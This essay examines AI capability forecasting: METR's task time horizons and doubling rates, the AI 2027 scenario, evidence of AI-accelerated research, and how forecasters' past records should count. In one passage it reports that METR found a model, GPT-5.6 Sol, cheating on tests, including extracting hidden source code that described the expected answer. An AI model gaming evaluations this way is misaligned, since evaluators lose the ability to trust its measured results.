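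Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two horizons imply that $\beta$ is about 0.6. With that value, the curve predicts success on 87% of half-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster. The success rate of about 50% near the horizon is an average, and results vary by task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who already knew the code would often finish much sooner.

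### The two doubling times

In its first analysis, in March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 of the models. The table gives the doubling time in days for each set of tasks.

| Models released | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
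| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

Growth has clearly been faster since 2024, but the measured rate depends on which tasks METR includes. The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

The two rates soon lead to very different forecasts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. The rate from 2025 predicts

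$$60 \times 2^{346/207} \approx 190 \text{ minutes}$$

for Opus 4.6, while the 89-day rate predicts about 900. METR measured 719, so the faster rate was about 25% too high and the slower one almost four times too low.

This comparison favors the faster rate because METR had fitted that rate to models released between 2024 and November 2025, which covers most of the 346 days. Only the last 73 days test it as a forecast. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the 89-day doubling time predicts about 570 minutes for Opus 4.6 and the long-run doubling time of 196.5 days predicts about 410, both too low. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so a single comparison can't show which rate is right.

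In March 2026, METR also removed a penalty from its fitting procedure that had made every curve too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The 719-minute horizon comes from the corrected procedure, while the 60- and 320-minute horizons come from the old one, under which Opus 4.6 could have measured as much as 900 minutes. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which includes models up to April 2026, gives METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

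### Why the trend has become hard to read

METR has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. Of its 228 tasks, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timings of people successfully completing just five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours. For a model that can do most of the tasks, the time horizon depends heavily on how the statistician extends the curve beyond the data. The table shows how METR's result for Opus 4.6 changes with some reasonable choices.

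| Choice | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, a better record on easy tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon. The model occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial, and the formula can fit these failures only with a shallow curve, which predicts more success on very long tasks. Without the failures, the curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

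Errors in task lengths matter because they can be large. About 80% of METR's estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many overestimates. METR is unsure how large this effect is, and its correction for Opus 4.6 could reasonably be anywhere from zero to 60%. All the alternatives in the table fall within the wide confidence intervals that METR already reports.

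When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The next month, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted these attempts. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that is more than a year of progress, so the result is consistent with almost any forecast.

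METR has since tested models on tasks beyond its original set. In September, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a larger update based on public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

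The models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their test designs had improved somewhat, as METR rated Opus 5.5's "borderline above the bar" when models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

### Arguments against extending the line

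One objection is that growth in task length will slow, as in the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. METR answers that it has seen no sign of slowing and that nobody can tell from early data where growth will level off, but neither point shows that exponential growth will continue.

A better reason to expect slower growth is the cost of computing power. AI companies have used several times as much each year as the year before, and they can't increase their budgets at that pace forever. Some of the acceleration since 2024 probably also came from a large increase in spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a program rewards its successes. Companies can make that change only once. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold without spending more in total, but one that already spends half can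 only double it.

Nobody knows when these limits will matter. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of the obstacles had changed several times during its research.

Others object that 50% reliability is too low to be useful. If the curve for Opus 4.6 held at every length, its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds, though this is probably too pessimistic because failures on trivial tasks distort the curve. METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure reliability at this level. It expects the horizon at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. Even so, a company that needs 99% reliability has to wait much longer for AI to handle tasks of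 a given length than one that can accept 50%.

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the measure itself in 2025, arguing that the time people need for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. METR accepts much of this and calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for difficulty. It has found similar exponential trends in other subjects, though with very different time horizons. These trends support the claim that AI is improving quickly in many fields, but a forecaster still can't use the time horizon for software to predict when AI will achieve something else.

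*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives the most direct evidence against using the trend to forecast real work. Naam used internal company figures and found that AI was 80% reliable only on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on METR's chart gave task lengths of roughly six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart implied.

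Some of this gap arises because the two sides count different people's time. METR's figures are for a newcomer to the project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap. The rest may arise because real work is messier, with no complete description of the task and no program to check the answer.

Progress at OpenAI looks faster when measured at a lower standard of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a rise in the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own.

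| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's formula to these figures, with each group placed at the geometric midpoint of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. This is close to METR's faster rates. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grows, from 13 minutes to 16. Two groups are too few for a reliable curve, especially so far from the data, but the calculation suggests that agents have become much better at hard tasks without becoming dependable on easy ones. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

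Testing outside the AI companies also shows that current systems still fall short of a good employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for staff.

### How AI 2027 built its forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Scott Alexander and three others. The scenario describes one possible future month by month. Its first major milestone is a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, an AI that does the programming involved in AI research far faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineer. AI research then speeds up, and each generation of AI helps build the next.

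AI 2027 used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the estimated length such a system would need. The second estimated when AI would match leading experts on a set of AI research problems, then added time because real jobs differ from those problems, for example by involving larger programs and less feedback.

In the first method, the authors gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then $n$ doublings take

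$$45 \times (1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months}$$

Ten doublings take 29 months, twenty take 40, and infinitely many take 45. If each doubling took a constant 4.5 months, twenty would take 90. The blogger titotal objected in 2025 that the assumption that doublings get shorter largely determines the answer. Under that assumption, even an enormous error in the required horizon moves the date by only a few months. The Extropian letter about computers doubling in subjective months had the same mathematical form.

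AI 2027 justifies the assumption by arguing that someone who can carry out a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project too, so later doublings may require fewer new skills. But Nguyen and Fithian found the opposite pattern for tasks of up to five hours. Nobody has enough data on month-long tasks to know which pattern will apply to them.

The forecasts after March 2027 have even less support from past data. They depend on how much a superhuman coder would speed up research, which AI 2027 had to estimate by judgment. AI 2027 also treats 2027 as the most likely single year, not the median. Kokotajlo's median when the scenario came out was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected a longer wait.

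### Grading AI 2027

Early in 2026 the AI 2027 team reviewed its forecasts for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a score predicted to rise by 10 points would rise by about 6.5. The team had expected coding agents to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, but the best scored about 75%. Most of the forecasts without numbers were roughly on schedule. In a later review the team put progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace.

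If the whole scenario ran at 65% of its planned speed, counting from April 2025, the superhuman coder would arrive in the spring of 2028 instead of March 2027. At 70 to 90%, it would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. These dates are rough because the scenario assumes that progress will accelerate, and a small early delay can postpone that acceleration. Like Kurzweil, the forecasters graded their own predictions, but they reported a clear shortfall instead of redefining the misses as successes.

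In November 2026, new evidence seemed to favor the original dates. Anthropic had allowed METR to study its research from the inside for 11 weeks. METR estimated that the models' abilities on well-defined tasks were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it considered this figure very uncertain. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged this to be several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

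Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks the acceleration could grow very quickly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the doubled pace in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If each had supplied half, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
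2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of each, so a threefold gain requires nine times as much work. Her range becomes four to nine.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so maintaining the faster pace requires more and more work. She therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

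If better AI keeps raising this number, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain, close to her estimate. But METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little effort and faster individual work doesn't necessarily speed up a whole company. Her calculation also assumes that the pace has doubled, which outsiders can't easily check.

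METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warns that Anthropic's index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites two economists who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause.

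Kokotajlo found the evidence convincing and wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all," as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Thezvi was more cautious than Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, and put the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He suggested that many people were only now reacting to what the companies had been reporting for months.

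On the length of real tasks, though, AI is far behind the scenario. By late 2026, the scenario's AI systems were supposed to complete programming tasks that would take people months. Naam calculates that such tasks are more than a hundred times as long as those AI can handle reliably inside the companies. AI 2027 had warned that times on METR's scale could differ greatly from times in real work, but newcomers' lack of experience can't explain a hundredfold difference. AI 2027 may therefore turn out to be right about how fast research would accelerate but wrong about the abilities this would require.

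### Kokotajlo's scenario from 2021

Many people took AI 2027 seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". He published this year-by-year story about AI in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The table compares some of its main forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2023, training the biggest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars | Roughly true, as GPT-4 cost more than $100 million |
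| In 2024, companies mostly refine their models instead of building much larger ones | Mostly true |
| In 2025, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Three years early, with Meta's program Cicero in 2022 |
| By 2026, AI assistants are in wide use | True, and somewhat earlier |
| Propaganda and censorship by AI divide the internet into separate political territories | Mostly false |

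This is an impressive record for 2021, when few people outside the field had used a language model. Kokotajlo also described programs that break a problem into steps and pass them between several copies of a model, which resembles how AI agents now work. His weakest forecasts were about politics and persuasion, which fits Wise's finding about older predictions of technology's effects.

A story like this is hard to grade fairly because Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, and readers who remember the ChatGPT boom can easily see it in passages that could have fitted other futures. The successful predictions also aren't independent, since they share the premise that larger language models would become much more useful. The story ended before AI began to automate its own research, so it is better evidence for Kokotajlo's judgment about language models than for the later months of AI 2027.

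### From AI research to physical technology

AI 2027 extends beyond software. In 2028, its AI systems design robots and direct the factories that build them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a bolder claim by Cotra, who expects that a year or two after superhuman AI takes over research, it will probably develop spacecraft that approach the speed of light, or the molecular nanotechnology that the Extropians had expected decades earlier.

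Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could quickly surpass human experts once it automates AI research. It is less convinced by the other part of this claim, that a shortage of excellent researchers is the main thing delaying such technologies. People have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how difficult each invention would be.

A simple calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose that thinking takes up 80% of the time in an engineering project, and building and testing take up the rest. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the project finishes

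$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/100} \approx 4.8$$

times sooner. Infinitely fast thinking would only raise this to five. Someone who expects faster progress can reply that a better designer needs fewer tests, and that a large population of AI systems could run many tests at once. They could also build more laboratories and robots, so the dispute depends partly on how fast physical industry can grow.

Fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply quickly, but Epoch AI considers this weak evidence about machines. It prefers the work of Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system and calculated that it could double in size within weeks if the economy already had abundant robot labor.

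In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 could control robots on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The robots solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. In a simulated test with two robot arms, the model also beat most AI systems built for the purpose. These results come from the company that sells the model, and robots that can do such tasks are still far from able to run a laboratory. But the results suggest that progress in general AI can carry over to physical skills, which Moravec's first generation of robots failed to acquire on schedule.

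Epoch AI suggests studying one technology at a time. A researcher would define the technology precisely, state what the AI can do and what equipment it controls, and estimate how long development would take. This extends exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out whether a future machine is possible. Exploratory engineering has had some successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early.

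Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they worked. The method also has limits. Neither calculation gave the date, and Drexler used similar reasoning to argue for assemblers, which nobody has built yet. Explicit assumptions about AI could at least clarify what people disagree about. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build assemblers within a few years, then smarter ones could too. If they could not, anyone who still expects assemblers soon would have to explain what greater intelligence would add.

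## How much a forecaster's past record should count

Few readers can check the reasoning behind a forecast like AI 2027, but anyone can ask whether the forecaster was right last time. The answer depends heavily on which old forecasts people count and how many separate successes or mistakes those forecasts contain.

### What a hit or a miss is worth

Suppose that a good method of making bold long-range forecasts is right half the time and a poor one a tenth of the time. A forecaster has made ten forecasts, and two came true. A hit is five times as likely with the good method (0.5 against 0.1), and a miss is 1.8 times as likely with the poor one (0.9 against 0.5). If the forecasts are independent, these factors multiply, and the record favors the poor method by

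$$\frac{1.8^8}{5^2} \approx 4.4$$

to 1. Someone who was undecided beforehand should now be about 82% sure that the method is poor.

If all ten forecasts rest on one assumption, the record is much weaker evidence, closer to a single miss, which favors the poor method by only 1.8 to 1. The table shows what different records imply for someone who starts out undecided.

| Record | Odds that the method is poor | Chance that it is poor | Chance that the next forecast comes true |
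|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 30% |
| Two hits in ten, all independent | 4.4 to 1 | 82% | 17% |
| Ten forecasts resting on one failed assumption | About 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 24% |
| Three hits in eleven, all independent | 0.9 to 1 | 47% | 31% |

In the last row, adding one forgotten success to the two hits in ten reverses the conclusion. Even the good method often misses in this example, so a miss is much weaker evidence than a hit. Critics and admirers can therefore each build a convincing case from the same career by selecting its failures or its successes.

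### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and that the best people could do was "die with dignity". Two months later Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, responded on the Effective Altruism Forum with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that this estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject at length, and he worried that newcomers were adopting it out of respect for Yudkowsky. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk this century was a few percent.

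Garfinkel supported his argument with some of Yudkowsky's older claims. (Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.)

| Claim | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology will arrive "no later than 2010" and by default cause human extinction | By 1999 | False |
| The Singularity Institute's AI will surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | 2001 | False |
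| A small team with little computing power will build an AI that rapidly improves itself and takes over | 2008 | Undecided, but unlikely |
| Misaligned AI has about a 50% chance of killing everyone | Early 2010s | Undecided |

The 2008 claim comes from a debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, which covered too many questions to have one winner. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson put more emphasis on computing power and data, and companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on both. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. Some commenters thought today's large, general neural networks fit Yudkowsky's side better. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought the gradual, widespread progress of recent years looked more like Hanson's predictions, but that Hanson's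 dates looked bad.

Commenters also objected to the age of the evidence. Yudkowsky wrote most of the nanotechnology essay at 17 and last revised it at about 20, and he disowns on his website everything he wrote up to 2001. One commenter compared quoting it to criticizing someone's high school essays. Garfinkel replied that very few people that age decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then start an organization to deal with it. He also thought this belief was strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one about AI.

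A disowned forecast still counts as part of a forecaster's record, but it is weaker evidence about their new forecasts if they have since found and corrected the mistake. Yudkowsky wrote at length about his early errors, but Garfinkel read these essays as mainly explaining why Yudkowsky had taken so long to worry about misaligned AI, with little about why his predicted dates were wrong. In his 2021 dialogue attacking brain-based forecasts, Yudkowsky himself brought up the dates he had predicted as a teenager and argued that stating them plainly had helped him notice that he was wrong.

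Others pointed out that Yudkowsky had been less certain than the criticism implied. He called his 2001 forecast "only a guess" that depended on funding, and one defender read its range of 2005 to 2020 as a 70% interval. A well-calibrated forecaster misses such intervals 30% of the time, so one miss would be unremarkable. It is more worrying that he expected his own small team to succeed with its first design. A colleague at MIRI who defended him on most other points called this "very dumb".

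Garfinkel himself called his examples "cherry-picked". He later explained that they were the first that came to mind from the many old papers and mailing lists he had read a few years earlier. Only two of them have clearly failed. In the illustration above, two independent misses would favor the view that a method is poor by 3.2 to 1, and one omitted hit would outweigh both.

Yudkowsky's defenders pointed to a successful forecast from 1999, when he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. One commenter found this impressive because AGI now seemed likely in the 2020s, and almost everyone else in 1999 would have put the chance of that at 0 or 1%. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky would have said about 30%, but Yudkowsky had published no probability. Two years later he had also moved his date to about 2008 or 2010, and the critic and the defender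 had each chosen the date that suited their case.

A broader defense is that Yudkowsky recognized the dangers of AI long before most experts did. One commenter compared him to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb years early but wrongly predicted that the Nazis would win the war. Nobody can yet grade Yudkowsky's warning as they can Szilard's, because so far it is mostly expert opinion that has changed. *Futurism's Track Record* suggests using such changes as a stand-in when nobody knows whether a technology is possible. In 1955, for example, very few leading thinkers expected AGI to be feasible, and by 1980 many more did.

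When more people come to take an idea seriously, that is reasonable evidence that it deserves attention, but it doesn't show that the first person to hold it had the right probability. Garfinkel notes that "one way to be early is to simply be excessively confident," and imagines someone who said in 2020 that full-scale nuclear war had a 50% chance of happening within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, though to nowhere near 50%. The early forecaster had noticed a real danger but was probably still overconfident.

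It is hard even to say who deserves credit for being early. Another commenter found a 1998 exchange on the Extropians' mailing list in which Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to choose its own morality. Bostrom had to explain that a highly intelligent AI need not behave morally, a point that later became one of the main arguments for worrying about AI.

### Good ideas and good probabilities

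Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. He argued that people who explore a new subject will have a mixed record, while those who make few claims have few failures to quote. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for this and still take Yudkowsky's ideas very seriously.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that exact probabilities matter a great deal to anyone dividing up money. Suppose that AI will cause human extinction with probability $q$, whatever else people do. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic then saves humanity only in the remaining $1-q$ of cases. If $q$ is 50%, this risk halves the long-term value of preventing the pandemic. It divides the value by 20 if $q$ is 95%, one commenter's guess at Yudkowsky's real view, and by 10,000 if $q$ is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard second-hand.

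Ngo's advice therefore suits someone choosing what to read, and Shah's suits someone choosing what to fund. After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, but he kept the narrower claim that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. Several of Yudkowsky's defenders also called him overconfident, which is better evidence for this claim than two predictions from his youth whose dates proved wrong.

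### Drexler's dates and his arguments

Members of the same forum later had a similar argument about Eric Drexler. One had recommended his recent writing on AI, in which Drexler argues that very powerful AI need not be a single agent with its own drives, and that people could get many of the benefits from systems that each do limited tasks. A critic brought up his failed 1995 forecasts for 2026 and asked why anyone should be interested in his predictions now, when hundreds of other people write about AI and many have never been so badly wrong.

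The member who had recommended Drexler replied that Drexler's strength was describing possible technologies, and that he rarely gave dates any more. The member thought it quite plausible that everything on the 1995 list would happen in the next thirty years. Drexler would then have been wrong by a factor of about two, which the member called "mostly a win". The critic offered to eat a hat if more than one of the predictions came true in that time.

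A forecast with an error of that size can still be informative. Suppose people in 1995 had no idea whether assemblers would take ten years or a thousand. That is a hundredfold range, or about 6.6 doublings. A forecast reliable to within a factor of two either way narrows it to two doublings. Such a forecast would help someone deciding whether to prepare for assemblers within their children's lifetimes, but not a company choosing when to build factories.

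The bigger problem is that this defense assumes the technologies will arrive, which is what the critic doubts. Doubling the original lead time of 31 years moves the forecast date to 2057, and until then nobody can show that Drexler was off by only a factor of two.

Three of his four misses depended heavily on the fourth, assemblers, so as evidence they are much closer to one miss than to four. Four independent misses would favor a poor method by about 10 to 1 in the earlier illustration. His early success with hypertext would outweigh a single miss, but it deserves less credit than the full 5 to 1 because hypertext was a much easier forecast.

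Drexler's current work mostly concerns how people could design AI systems, so the dates he got wrong are only loosely relevant to it. The critic's better objection was that Drexler's arguments about the shape of the future had also been very persuasive and badly wrong. If assemblers turn out to be impossible, that would be a good reason to distrust his other arguments about what engineers can build. For now, his record is a strong reason to ignore any date he gives and a weaker reason to doubt his claims about what is possible. It matters least for arguments that readers can check themselves, though it may help them decide whether to check them.

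### Matthews's change of mind

People can also come to trust a group more because of its old forecasts. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference and found that most people there wanted to talk about the dangers of AI. He then warned in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from helping poor people and animals. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says it is now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

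He had assumed that if AI were about to transform the world, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks these institutions were bad at predicting the future, or had little reason to try. Their lack of preparation would have been good evidence against such a change only if they had been looking carefully. He had also distrusted any argument that required much imagination, which ruled out almost every argument for transformative AI in 2015.

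Matthews now takes this community's predictions much more seriously. He cites forecasts about AI in 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024, and he considers them very accurate except on revenue. He also cites *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. Spending was on course for $650 to $700 billion. Matthews is still very skeptical of forecasts that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses them.

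He works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk, so he isn't an outside judge. His evidence also suffers from survivorship bias, because people remember the forecasters who were right and forget the rest. If 1,000 people each make three bold forecasts with a 10% chance of coming true by luck, on average one person will get all three right. That person will seem to be a skilled forecaster, and the other 999 will probably be overlooked. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* warned that studying old predictions without choosing them systematically may leave only the ones that were right or spectacularly wrong.

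The people Matthews remembers meeting in 2015 include Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of its AI model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He says he doesn't remember everyone he met, and he would naturally remember those who became important. Survivorship bias can't explain his whole case, because he singled out this community in print in 2015, when nobody knew how AI would develop. But he did choose with hindsight which members and forecasts to mention.

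The community's successes overlap as much as Drexler's failures do. Most of its correct forecasts depended on AI continuing to improve quickly as developers used more computing power. If one correct forecast favors a good method by 5 to 1, three independent ones would favor it by 125 to 1, but three that share an assumption favor it by closer to 5 to 1.

How good the record looks also depends on which forecasts are counted. A record that starts in 2015 and covers only AI looks excellent. But Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson were on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and a record that starts there includes many failed forecasts, including those about nanotechnology. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong. The AI-only record is probably the better guide to what AI will do next year. The Extropians' failures are more relevant to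 forecasts of 30% growth or robot factories, which also depend on physical technology and economics.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Matthews praises Cotra for her accuracy, but Yudkowsky considers her one of his main examples of a forecaster who was wrong. In 2025 he publicly criticized Open Philanthropy for promoting her biological anchors report, whose median date was about 2050. He also objected to a report by Joe Carlsmith, another researcher there, which put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky believed that these views had determined who received funding before ChatGPT, at the expense of better views. He asked insiders for evidence that he was wrong.

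Carlsmith split the route to catastrophe into several steps and multiplied their probabilities. Yudkowsky considers this method misleading because small errors in the steps compound. Six steps at 60% each give a total of about 5%, while six at 80% give 26%. Multiplying the steps guards against the Extropians' kind of overconfidence. But it can also lead forecasters to dismiss a real danger if they underestimate each step, or forget that whatever makes one step happen may make the others more likely.

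People who knew Open Philanthropy replied that many of its staff had expected AI sooner than 2050 and thought the risk was above 10%. They said that much of its AI safety funding had been aimed at those possibilities, partly because staff thought they could achieve more in those cases. Yudkowsky had already said that private disagreement among the staff would not impress him, and that he wanted to know whose opinions determined the grants. The grants would be the best evidence of that, since published reports don't show why an organization funds something.

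Cotra's date now looks too late, as Yudkowsky argued at the time, but it is harder to show that he had a better one. He avoided giving official dates, though in 2017 he bet Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that AGI might take surprisingly long, and that a child conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, in about 2028. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than publishing a wrong answer. This is a fair criticism of a bad model, but we can't check the accuracy of a forecaster who never names a date.

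Judging a forecaster fairly also requires comparing her predictions with those of others. In 2022, superforecasters predicted that the most expensive AI training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, and that the figure would reach $100 million by 2030. GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million by 2023. Cotra, who had expected a billion-dollar run by 2025, was much closer than these experienced forecasters on spending, which she could project from existing trends.

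One participant noted that forecasts can also fail by being too early. If AGI does not arrive in 2027, Aschenbrenner's report and others that pointed to that year will look worse, and Cotra's caution will look better. Matthews and Yudkowsky can both be right about Cotra so far, because Matthews is judging her one-year forecasts and Yudkowsky is judging a thirty-year forecast, and her record on one kind is weak evidence about her record on the other.

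### False alarms

By 2012, Armstrong and Sotala's collection contained 15 failed predictions of human-level AI. These failures are much better evidence that the next forecast will fail than that human-level AI will never exist.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that some technology is possible and will arrive within a century, and that if so, it is equally likely to arrive in any of the ten decades. A forecaster announces it for the first decade, then the second, then the third, and is wrong each time. In the earlier illustration, three misses favor a poor method by 5.8 to 1, which raises the chance that this forecaster's method is poor from 50% to 85%. The chance that the technology will arrive at all within the century becomes

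$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.7}{0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2} \approx 74\%$$

so it has barely fallen. The chance of arrival in the next decade has even risen, from 8% to 10.5%, because fewer decades are left.

False alarms lower the chance that an event will ever happen much more when there was good reason to expect it early. If a technology had a 90% chance of arriving in the first three decades, assuming it was possible, then three decades without it would cut the chance that it ever arrives from 80% to 29%. So it matters whether Drexler and Yudkowsky guessed the dates for nanotechnology or derived them from the same reasoning that convinced them it was possible. Yudkowsky's date relied partly on microscopes that could already move single atoms. Nobody has built an assembler with those microscopes, so at the very least the remaining steps were much harder than he thought.

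Nobody would be alive to see a forecast of extinction come true, so a commenter on Garfinkel's essay argued that people should not count their own survival as evidence against Yudkowsky's old fears. Another commenter replied with a story in which a friend is 99% sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding every minute. Twelve hours pass without an explosion, and the friend starts to worry about the light fixture. If survival counts as evidence, the first ten minutes are enough to lower the 99% to about 9%.

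The first commenter conceded the point uneasily, because someone who correctly predicts extinction can never collect on a bet. The puzzle hardly affects the 2010 date for nanotechnology, since people could easily have survived the invention of assemblers long enough to notice them.
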